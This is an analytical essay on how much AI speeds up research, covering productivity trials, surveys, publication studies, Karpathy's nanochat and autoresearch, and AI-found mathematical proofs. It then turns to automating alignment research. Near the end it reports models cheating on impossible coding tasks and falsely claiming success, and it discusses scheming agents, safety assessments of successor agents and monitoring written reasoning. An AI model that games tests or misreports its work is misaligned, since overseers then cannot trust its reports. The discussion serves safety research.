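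Later surveys report larger gains. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, cites with caution an Anthropic survey from March 2026 in which the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI (Kwa 2026). Leike's informal poll of Anthropic's alignment managers in late 2025 implied that AI made each researcher only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. Better models may explain part of the difference, but the questions were also very different. The survey asked respondents how much more they produced with AI, while Leike's poll asked managers how much of their team they would give up to keep it. It is easier to report a fourfold gain than to say one would give up three-quarters of one's team.

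Some of these surveys were also small. METR (2026) notes that fewer than 20 people answered each of the surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. System cards are reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Mythos Preview included a Slack poll of 130 people.

### Why people misjudge their speed-up

To report a speed-up, people have to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, which they never observe. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Some of them found that working with AI took less effort, and they may have assumed it also took less time.

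Even an accurate estimate of how much AI sped up a task can mislead. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour that would have taken two days by hand, but the researcher would never have spent two days on it, because it wasn't worth that much. Anthropic's staff estimated that they would not have done 27 per cent of their Claude-assisted work without Claude.

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers separately how AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. They included 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answer for value was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

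METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may not be typical.

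Records of people's work can replace some of the guesswork, though they have the same difficulty measuring value. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same result. Dividing those estimates by the time each person spent gave time-savings factors of about 1.5 to 13. For one person, nearly half of the estimated time was for work they would not have done without AI.

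Those savings also apply only to the work people did with Claude Code. In METR's example, a researcher who spends half the day coding at four times the normal speed and the other half in meetings is 2.5 times as fast overall. METR therefore regards its figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain in productivity.

Epoch AI, a research group, used language models in a similar way to estimate how long people without AI would have needed to write the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also regards its estimate as an upper limit, because without AI, OpenAI's engineers would have built less or something different.

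### From lines of code to research

Kwa tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff were producing from how much more code they wrote. The company had reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors completed eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa's simplest model treats research output as

code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If the amount of other work stays the same and code increases eightfold, research output grows by 8^β. Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time, which gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research. For someone who spent only a quarter of their time coding, the same model gives about 1.7.

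This model assumes that extra code is useful even if researchers do no more thinking, reading or discussion. If each project instead needed the same mix of coding and other work as before, making half the work eight times faster would raise output only 1.8 times. Kwa argues that the mix can't be that fixed, because then even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code, as researchers would have needed the time they saved for everything else. That is a good argument if Anthropic needed all the new code, but researchers may write more code than is useful because writing it has become easy and enjoyable.

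AI-written code may also be longer. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for a figure in the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa prefers an estimate of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, put the effect of AI on the company's overall progress "well short of" a doubling, with the gains in engineering rather than research judgment. Researchers' output could still have more than doubled, because overall progress also depends on computing power. By one rough formula that Kwa cites, multiplying researchers' output by 2.8 would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.8. Carlsmith argues that many alignment experiments need less computing power than capabilities research, so alignment might gain more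 from the same increase in output.

The table expresses these results as multiples, so 1 means no change and 2 means twice as fast or twice as much.

| Source | Period | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | February–June 2025 | Time on real tasks, with random assignment | 0.84 |
| METR, returning developers | From August 2025 | The same, with many tasks withheld | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
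| METR, new developers | From August 2025 | The same, with many tasks withheld | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | Self-reported productivity | 1.5 |
| METR, session records | January 2026 | A model's estimate of time saved on tasks done with AI | 1.5 to 13 |
| METR, survey | February–April 2026 | Self-reported value of work | 1.4 to 2 |
| METR, survey | February–April 2026 | Self-reported speed | 3 |
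| Kwa | April–June 2026 | Research output inferred from amount of code | About 2.5 |

The people, tasks and models all differ, so the table can't show how quickly the benefit of AI has grown. It does show that estimates without a comparison group tend to be higher than those from the trials.

### Whether scientists publish more

Publication records cover far more people than trials or surveys. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They trained a program to flag abstracts with word choices typical of language models. They treated an author's first flagged abstract as the start of that author's language model use, then compared the author's output before and after it with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

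Authors who started using language models posted 36 per cent more papers in a repository covering physics, mathematics and computer science, 53 per cent more in biology and 60 per cent more in the social sciences. In biology and the social sciences, the increase reached almost 90 per cent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from writing English more quickly, which would not have sped up the research itself.

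The timing of adoption also makes it hard to tell whether language models increased output. An author who is having a productive year posts more abstracts, so the program has more chances to flag one. Language models would then appear to have increased the author's output even if they had no effect. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and do not claim to show causation. Their data end in mid-2024, before reasoning models and capable coding agents were available.

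More papers do not necessarily mean more useful research. Among papers with no sign of a language model, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a journal or conference. When a model seemed to have helped, more complex writing went with a lower chance of publication. Polished writing no longer served as even a rough sign of careful work. This may be a bigger problem for readers of conceptual alignment research than for most, since they often have no experiment to check.

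Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, found a much larger difference in output over a longer period. They searched 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025 for signs that the researchers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations.

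The difference remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. But ambitious scientists, or those with better equipment and more colleagues, might use AI more and publish more. Scientists in these papers also mostly used older AI, such as programs that classify images, to analyse data. The threefold difference therefore does not measure how much a coding agent or chatbot speeds up research.

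### Whether AI draws researchers towards data-rich subjects

Hao and colleagues also found that papers using AI covered a narrower range of topics. They turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then took batches of papers and measured how far each batch spread, using

max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖

where *p*ᵢ is the position of a paper and *c* is the average position of the batch. This is the distance from the centre of the batch to its most distant paper. The median spread was 4.63 per cent smaller for papers that used AI than for those that did not, and the researchers found a narrowing in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

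Data availability seemed to be a major reason. Scientists used AI more on topics with plentiful data, whereas funding and a topic's earlier impact had almost no relation to AI use. Hao and colleagues worry that science will neglect questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena.

These records cannot show that AI drew anyone away from such questions. Scientists who already worked with large datasets may have had more use for AI, in which case AI papers would cover fewer topics even if no scientist had changed subject. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow individual scientists and see whether they moved towards data-rich topics after they started using AI. Papers using AI made up less than 1 per cent of the total, so a narrower range among them does not mean that science as a whole became narrower.

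Kusumegi and colleagues did follow individual authors, and found that their reading became more varied after they began using language models. They cited 12 per cent more books, along with slightly newer and less famous papers. This doesn't contradict the other result, because people can read more widely while working on the same topics. The two results also involve different tools. An image classifier needs many examples of whatever a scientist is studying, but a language model can help to write code for a subject with hardly any data.

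For alignment research, the nearest equivalent of plentiful data may be a good benchmark. Agents like those of Chen and colleagues need scores to improve their methods, so researchers who rely on such agents might move to problems that have scores. The number of alignment papers could then rise quickly with little progress on tasks that are hard to supervise. Neither study of publication records tests this, because Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, and Kusumegi and colleagues left out the main areas of AI research when they measured output.

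The economics paper *AI in Science* describes human judgment as indispensable for some tasks, particularly where data are sparse. But the paper assumes this in its account of research, so it is not independent evidence that AI helps less in such areas.

### The materials paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024, an economics PhD student at MIT posted a paper that seemed to provide much stronger evidence than publication records could. It described tracking about a thousand scientists at a large company before and after the company introduced an AI tool for generating new materials. According to the paper, the tool increased the number of materials they discovered by 44 per cent. The student submitted the paper to a leading economics journal, and many people cited it as evidence that AI speeds up scientific discovery.

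Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists thanked in the paper, later became concerned about it and alerted the university. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025), MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the repository where the student had posted it. MIT did not publish the findings of its investigation, citing student privacy. The student had left the university.

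Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke publicly because the paper was influencing discussions and forecasts about AI and science, although no journal had published it. Its result should no longer be used as evidence for or against the idea that AI speeds up discovery. Some reviews and forecasts from late 2024 and early 2025 may still depend on it, so it is worth checking whether their conclusions hold without it.

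### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured how much AI speeds up alignment researchers on work with little precedent. Individual accounts, such as Andrej Karpathy's description of writing the training codebase nanochat, cover less familiar work but have no comparison group.

A trial could address the question directly by giving alignment researchers some tasks with a large literature and others with a small one, and deciding at random which tasks they may use AI for. The two kinds of task would have to be equally difficult and equally easy to check. Other experts could then grade the results without knowing which ones involved AI.

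Such a trial would need to be large. METR's 246 tasks gave a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent for the slowdown. A trial would need about four times as many tasks, or roughly a thousand, to measure the difference in AI's effect between two equally large groups of tasks with the same precision. At two hours each, they would take about 2,000 hours of researchers' time, and few open questions in alignment can be answered in two hours.

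## Case reports: a hand-written training codebase and new mathematics

A well-documented project can show where an AI system helped and where it got in the way, which is often hard to see in averages from trials and surveys. Since October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has several times described his attempts to use AI agents on one codebase. In 2026, AI systems also solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. None of these cases has a comparison group, but they involve more novel work than most of the trials.

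### Writing nanochat by hand

In October 2025, Karpathy released nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every stage of building a small chatbot like ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *nanochat* that anyone could rent a machine with eight GPUs and train the chatbot in four hours for about $100. Karpathy wrote almost all of the code himself, using autocomplete to finish lines he had started. In a post quoted on Hacker News, he said he had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful". He thought the code was possibly "too far off the data distribution", meaning that it had too little precedent in their training data.

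He gave a fuller account that month in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. One example concerned training on eight GPUs at once. Each GPU calculates how the weights should change based on its own share of the text, and the GPUs then combine their results. Programmers usually do this with a standard component of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Karpathy had written his own routine instead, but the models kept trying to put the standard component back. They also used outdated functions and added error handling that he didn't want.

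The models could read Karpathy's routine. Their trouble came mostly from having learned from many programs that do the job the usual way, and less from a shortage of examples. McCoy and colleagues found a similar bias when GPT-4 deciphered messages into sentences more ordinary than the originals. If an alignment researcher deliberately departs from standard practice in one way, an agent might likewise keep undoing the change.

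Patel asked why this was hard, given that the techniques in nanochat had already appeared in papers. Karpathy answered that the models knew the techniques but could not fit them into his code, with its particular style and assumptions. On Hacker News, one reader thought nanochat was not very unusual, since its mathematics and concepts are well understood. Another replied that a rare combination of familiar parts can still mislead a model, and described a model that repeatedly replaced important formulas in the reader's own code with the textbook versions.

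Agents did help with two parts of nanochat, a routine report and a faster version of the tokenizer written in the programming language Rust. The tokenizer splits text into the pieces a model reads. Karpathy was fairly new to Rust, but models have a great deal of Rust code to learn from. He also had tests and a Python version that he fully understood, so the new code was easy to check and there was a complete description of what it should do.

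The rest of nanochat lacked both close precedent and a good way to check an agent's work. Karpathy wanted short, readable code that people could learn from, and no test could measure whether an agent was producing it. His explanation for the failure may be right, but the case doesn't rule out other explanations.

### The same code in 2026

By January 2026, nanochat had a *Leaderboard* recording how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a combination of 22 tests. OpenAI had needed 168 hours and about $43,000 to train GPT-2 on the hardware of the time.

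Agents did not succeed at lowering the time at first. On 6 February, Yuchen Jin of the University of Washington reported that Codex 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 could lower it. Karpathy still thought they couldn't, according to gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026). Jin and Karpathy may have had different standards for an improvement, because Karpathy also weighs each gain against how much it complicates the code and expects it to work for models of other sizes.

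Around the start of March, Karpathy gave eight agents, four built on Claude and four on Codex, a GPU each and a small research problem: to remove a part of nanochat that limits how extreme the model's output scores can be, without making the model worse. Rhodes reports in *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment* that running the agents in parallel worked, but that their scientific judgment was not good enough.

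Karpathy then built *autoresearch* (2026), a system that demands much less judgment. An agent edits a single file, trains a small model for exactly five minutes and checks one metric, validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it has not trained on. If the metric has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries something else. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. A person writes the agent's instructions, and the agent cannot alter the code that prepares the data or calculates the score.

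A private version of autoresearch ran for about two days on a 12-layer nanochat model, trying roughly 700 changes and keeping about 20, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now* (2026). The gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer model. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026), one change added a missing scaling factor to the model's attention mechanism, the part that relates words to one another. Karpathy had tuned this code himself and overlooked the problem.

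The table shows each record on the leaderboard up to mid-March. The last row comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarises codebases.

| Date in 2026 | Hours to beat GPT-2 | Main change | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Starting point | Karpathy |
| 2 February | 2.91 | Faster, less precise arithmetic | Karpathy |
| 5 February | 2.76 | More text in each training step | Karpathy |
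| 3 March | 2.02 | A different training dataset | Another contributor, then Karpathy |
| 9 March | 1.80 | About 20 small changes | autoresearch |
| 14 March | 1.65 | Further changes | autoresearch |

The record of 9 March cut the time by 11 per cent, more than either of Karpathy's changes in February. The result is unlikely to be a fluke. When he trained the previous record-holder seven times, its test scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven were below GPT-2's score of 0.2565. Five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.269, above the best of those seven, despite a shorter training schedule.

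People found the biggest single improvement, a change of dataset that cut the time by 27 per cent. Karpathy had tried three other datasets without success before a contributor found one that worked. An agent could not have made this discovery in the public version of autoresearch, because the dataset is in a file it may not edit. Whoever sets up such a loop therefore has to guess in advance which files the improvements will come from.

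### What else changed

Karpathy's reports come from the same person working on the same code, which makes them an unusually good before-and-after comparison. But several other things changed between October and March:

- The models were newer. Codex 5.3 and Opus 4.6 did not exist when Karpathy wrote nanochat.
- In October the agents had to help create a codebase in one person's style. In March they only had to adjust a working one.
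- Autoresearch had a reliable score that took five minutes to obtain.
- nanochat had been public for five months. One Hacker News reader had predicted that it would soon be part of the data distribution, and some of the newer models may have trained on it.

The score probably mattered a great deal. The eight-agent trial and autoresearch were days apart, so better models are unlikely to explain the different results. Willison makes a similar point about another project, where a company's chief executive used the same approach to make software faster. It had 974 tests to catch mistakes, and a script that measured speed gave the agent a goal it could act on. But the eight agents could also measure whether a change made the model worse. Their problem was harder, and they had to work out for themselves which experiments would settle it.

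Some critics quoted by Fortune (2026) said that Karpathy had merely rediscovered part of AutoML, which laboratories have used for years to search automatically for better model designs and settings. Unlike AutoML, an agent can read research papers and form hypotheses about what to try. A search over preset options could have found a missing scaling factor only if somebody had listed it as an option. Still, most of this work is tuning, which has an enormous research literature.

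In October, Karpathy had blamed the agents' failures on scarce precedent, but by March 2026 he mostly blamed missing context. He had hardly typed any code since December, according to *Karpathy: Agents Flip Coding to Loopy Autonomy*, a summary of a podcast from that March. In Versolexis's transcript of the podcast, he said that when agents fail, it mostly feels as if the user lacks skill, for example because the instructions are poor or the agent has no good memory tool. His opinion can't settle which explanation is right, but the code had not become more conventional in the meantime.

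### Two old problems in mathematics

Autoresearch improved a model by small steps. Mathematics offers examples in which AI systems found answers that specialists had sought for decades.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator, in this setting, is a rule that moves every point of a space while respecting addition and scaling, and that never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor. A rotation of ordinary space about a vertical axis is a simple example. It maps the axis to itself and the horizontal plane to itself, so the axis and the plane are invariant subspaces. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space that still has lengths and angles, must leave some smaller subspace invariant in this way. (The subspace must also be closed, meaning that it contains the limits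 of its own sequences.)

Claude constructed an operator *T* for which the answer is no. The only closed subspaces that *T* maps into themselves are the single point zero and the whole space.

Claude's proof is also available in Lean, a language that lets a program check every logical step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent test of the Lean proof. The auditors rebuilt it on their own machine, and three separate proof checkers accepted it. They also confirmed that the formal statement concerned Hilbert spaces. This mattered because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples in the 1980s on Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. When the auditors removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, the proof failed as expected.

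The literature on this problem was large, but part of it was misleading. Two papers posted in 2023, one of them by Enflo, claimed that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. A model that followed the most recent claims would have tried to prove the wrong answer.

In October, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves focus. Waves can focus very sharply, as sunlight does through a lens, but Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that the most extreme focusing cannot last, so the average over a period of time is much milder than the worst moment. Mathematicians had proved this in two dimensions in 2019. The model's proof covers every dimension and uses a new auxiliary equation, as 凤凰网's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) explains.

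The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment of length one in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture is that it must still have dimension *n* in *n*-dimensional space. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case in 2025, but their proof did not extend directly to higher dimensions. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), OpenAI's model produced its proof on 18 October and completed a Lean version the next day, and the company released both.

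A proof checker covers only what somebody has translated into its language. On 4 December, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the conjecture that every space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also smooth in the same way. The proof checker Lean accepted the one counterexample needed to disprove it. The accompanying papers also claim, for instance, that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but Lean did not check that claim, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

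### The search for high-rank curves

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, drew a more cautious lesson from a different problem on 19 November. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form

*y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*

Mathematicians are interested in the solutions that are fractions. On some curves, a simple procedure can generate infinitely many of these solutions from one starting solution. These curves have rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting solutions, and so on. Nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

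The record rose from at least 28 in 2006 to at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31, and people using AI have since found thousands more. Three curves now have rank at least 32. Samuel Li, one of the searchers, estimates that he and others have examined about 10 billion billion curves.

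All the new curves come from a technique that Noam Elkies developed in 2006, which slices a particular kind of surface into curves likely to have high rank. For decades, people knew of only one surface useful for this, and Li has found several more since August. But no person or AI system has shown any sign of a method that would produce arbitrarily high ranks. Lewis Combes, one of the mathematicians who found a curve of rank 32, had half expected a new record every week after the August announcements.

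Difficulty in checking answers can't explain this, because a computer can show that a curve has rank at least 32 by confirming that 32 listed solutions are independent. The literature is also large. As Quanta suggests, progress seems to require a new idea, but the searches are weak evidence that AI systems can't supply one. Faster searching helps to find record curves, and the column does not report that anyone used a leading model on the deeper question of whether ranks have a limit, which people have not answered either. The local smoothing proof did need a new construction, so these models can produce new ideas in at least some cases.

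### New answers from a large literature

The proofs are strong evidence that models can find new answers, even to questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. They are much weaker evidence about what models can do in fields where little has been written, because mathematics has centuries of text and both problems had many papers of their own. Claude could learn from the Banach-space counterexamples, and OpenAI's model from the proof in two dimensions. The physics problems in TheoPhysEval were similar in this respect, though far easier.

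Of these cases, nanochat comes closest to lacking precedent, because little code existed in Karpathy's style, but its ingredients were well known. Far fewer papers address questions such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

Mathematicians also agree on what their questions mean. The auditors could confirm that the formal statement matched the invariant subspace problem because everyone uses the same definition of a Hilbert space. If a model instead proved that a certain training method never produces a deceptive system, Lean could confirm the proof, but researchers have no agreed definition of deception to compare with the one the proof uses.

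This difference becomes more important as proofs get longer. In November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Nobody can read that much, so confidence in the result has to come from the millions of lines of Lean that Alpöge released with it, which a computer can check. A similarly long argument that a new model is safe would be almost useless without an equivalent check.

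### Failures that go unreported

Companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom list all the ones they tried. If a company publishes five proofs, its model might have attempted ten problems or a thousand, for a success rate of 50 per cent or 0.5 per cent. A valid proof still shows that a model can solve that problem, but without the number of attempts, nobody can say how often a mathematician should expect such help or how much computing time it would take.

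An exception is Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026), which reports that Claude failed when a staff member asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. During the attempt, however, Claude improved a related result about what fraction of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function behave as the hypothesis predicts. Anthropic therefore had a success to announce along with the failure, which would have made a less interesting post on its own.

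Claude at first doubted this finding and reached it only after some encouraging prompts. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned from its training data that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited. If so, old text about AI can make a model give up too early, and this may explain some unreported failures. Three months later, Alpöge announced his proof of the hypothesis itself.

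Karpathy's reports are more useful here because they include failures. In October he described what the agents did badly, and in February he disputed a more favourable report. He also gave a rough count of the changes that autoresearch tried, of which only about 3 per cent were worth keeping. By Li's estimate, three elliptic curve records came from about 10¹⁹ candidates. Both searches were practical only because rejecting a failure took so little effort.

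Agents look less capable in a systematic test than in Karpathy's best result. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, the company Intology gave Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch problems on which people had already made progress, and the agents recovered only 9.3 per cent of that progress. They spent most of their computing time tuning settings and rarely tried a new algorithm. Claude Code and Autoresearch considered new algorithms more often, but usually did not implement them.

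Selection also affects the comparison between mathematics and alignment. When a model proves a theorem, a proof checker can verify the proof within hours, and the company has a result to announce. If a model had an equally good idea about how to judge the safety of future systems, researchers might argue about it for years or fail to notice it among many plausible but worse ideas. The public record would therefore contain more successes in mathematics even if models were equally good at both.

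## What the evidence means for plans to automate alignment research

A company that wants agents to take over alignment research needs to know how much of the work they can do, and whether people would notice the agents' mistakes. In the experiments so far, agents have done best where they could use a reliable score to track their progress, even when the answer was new. The company's plan therefore depends largely on how much of the field people can score reliably.

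### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, researchers try to improve a clear measurement, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In normal science, they ask less clear-cut questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or which explanation fits the data, but further experiments or mathematics can settle many of them. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people have neither kind of check by the time they need an answer, so they can only evaluate the work by thinking and arguing about it.

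How clever an idea is doesn't determine whether it counts as conceptual research in this sense. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Topics can also move from conceptual to empirical research. Researchers could once only argue about whether a model might deceive the people training it, but now they run experiments on the question.

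The table places some of the main tasks of alignment research in these categories.

| Task | Kind of research | How people can tell whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Train a strong model on a weak model's labels | Number go up | Share of the performance gap recovered |
| Reduce sycophancy or reward hacking | Number go up | Benchmarks, including some the researcher never saw |
| Find the internal steps that lead a model to give a false account of its reasoning | Normal science | Change those steps and see whether the behaviour changes |
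| Learn whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere | Normal science | Repeat the experiment and test rival explanations |
| Define what it means for a system to be an agent | Conceptual | Argument, plus proofs for any theorems |
| Identify a danger that no existing model poses | Conceptual | Argument, until someone can build a test |
| Combine the evidence into a verdict on a new model's safety | Conceptual, based on experiments | Judgment |

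Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental tasks, because people have a good record of judging normal science. He worries most about conceptual tasks, but he found in April 2025 that leading models were decent at philosophy, and better than most smart undergraduates. This fits the idea that plentiful text can make a model competent without an automatic scorer. But philosophers largely agree on what makes a good argument, even when they disagree about the conclusion, so they can recognise good undergraduate work. It is harder to tell how much a model's competence helps on a question that has divided experts for decades.

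### Why capabilities research may speed up more

Capabilities researchers have many measurable targets to improve, so AI may speed up their work more than it speeds up alignment research. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), the same formula used earlier for the effect of faster coding. The inputs in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured these shares.

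| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | It takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

Suppose AI makes checkable work ten times faster, and that 90 per cent of capabilities research is checkable but only 60 per cent of alignment research is. In a year, capabilities researchers would do 5.3 years' worth of work and alignment researchers 2.2. Even if AI did the checkable work instantly, alignment researchers would do only 2.5 years' worth, because the other 40 per cent would take as long as before. To reach 5.3 at that speed, they would need AI to take over at least 81 per cent of their work.

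After such a speed-up, people would spend 87 per cent of the remaining time on the work that AI had not made faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise predicts that the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' effort and hold back progress. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

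Capabilities research also has parts that AI doesn't speed up much. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, overall AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is one part of the labour, and progress also depends on computing power and data.

In response to the worry about unequal speed-ups, Carlsmith argues that capabilities researchers also have to judge results without a clear score. An agent that flatters its users could give a company a bad plan for building better AI just as easily as a bad plan for making it safe. Companies also want AI to design products and cure diseases, so they have strong commercial reasons to find ways to judge such work, which alignment researchers could also use. But Carlsmith acknowledges that a mistake in a safety assessment could be much worse than a failed training run, which wastes time and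 money. A company might also automate capabilities research first and leave the other sciences until there is little time left.

Many alignment experiments need less computing power than capabilities research, which could narrow the gap. But Carlsmith points out that this would change if ordinary pre-training produced models with hidden goals, since researchers would then have to repeat pre-training in many different ways.

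Some alignment methods have come out of general AI progress. Pachocki gives the example of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which became possible only when developers built models that reason in words. But OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this method as its models get better at controlling their reasoning and at completing tasks without it. Faster capabilities research may therefore undermine some of the alignment methods it produces.

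### How errors could add up to false confidence

The arithmetic so far depends on the assumption that the extra research is sound. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that it might contain serious unnoticed errors, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

Some plans to automate alignment research involve a series of increasingly capable agents. People and the current agents study the next one and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that it is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the risk looks low enough, the company puts the new agent to work, and it helps to assess its own successor. A mistake in one assessment could then affect all the later ones.

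Assessing whether a powerful AI system is safe involves tasks that are hard to supervise. Researchers cannot safely test the system by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so they have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from the results about the powerful system. They also have to decide which lines of research deserve more work and whether they have missed an important one.

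Agents will make mistakes on such tasks, as people do, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers may also have too much to read, and they may be unable to follow some arguments.

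Current models sometimes misrepresent their work when a task is too hard. In test results that the paper cites, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. The testers could catch this because they knew the tasks had no honest solution, but they would not know whether an open question in alignment had one.

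A safety assessment can also go wrong when every paper behind it is sound. Suppose researchers initially think a new agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers then each report that it passed a safety test. An honest agent would always pass each test, and a scheming one would pass half the time. If the tests are independent, the probability that the agent is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent.

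Now suppose that all ten tests rest on the same assumption about how models work. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is false, in which case the tests give reassuring results whatever the agent is like. The probability that a scheming agent passes all ten is then

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the probability that the agent is scheming, given that it passed, is about 9 per cent. That is some 90 times higher than the researchers would calculate if they treated the tests as independent. A thousand more papers based on the same assumption would hardly change it. These numbers are invented, but they show why an agent that writes papers very quickly may add little to what people know about safety.

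In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Their error did little harm in the meantime. But if a company releases a dangerous AI system because of an overconfident assessment, the system may cause harm before anyone corrects the mistake.

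Bowkis and colleagues distinguish false confidence from a programme's failure to find a way to align the next agent. People who know they have failed can wait or try something else, but people with false confidence go ahead. More agents and computing time may help with slow progress, but they could make false confidence worse by giving reviewers even more to read.

Scarce precedent is most dangerous when the work is also hard to check. When a task has a good scoring method, an agent with too little to go on gets a low score, so the failure is visible. If there is no such method, the same agent may write something fluent but wrong, as GPT-4 did when it produced plausible sentences from rare ciphers.

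The paper relies on argument and does not estimate how often agents would make undetected errors, or how much worse they would be than human researchers, who also share assumptions and overlook mistakes. Agents have at least one advantage, because they can record every step of their work, which makes it easier for others to look for errors later. But reviewers would need the time to read those records and the ability to recognise errors in them.

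### The case for going ahead

Like Leike in 2022, Wen and colleagues start from the shortage of alignment researchers. The more time people spend on well-defined problems, the less they have for the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgment. If agents took over the well-defined problems, people could concentrate on the rest. In the illustrative case above, researchers who used to spend 40 per cent of their time on work that agents can't do could spend nearly all their time on it. They would get about two and a half times as much of that work done, even with no help from AI on it.

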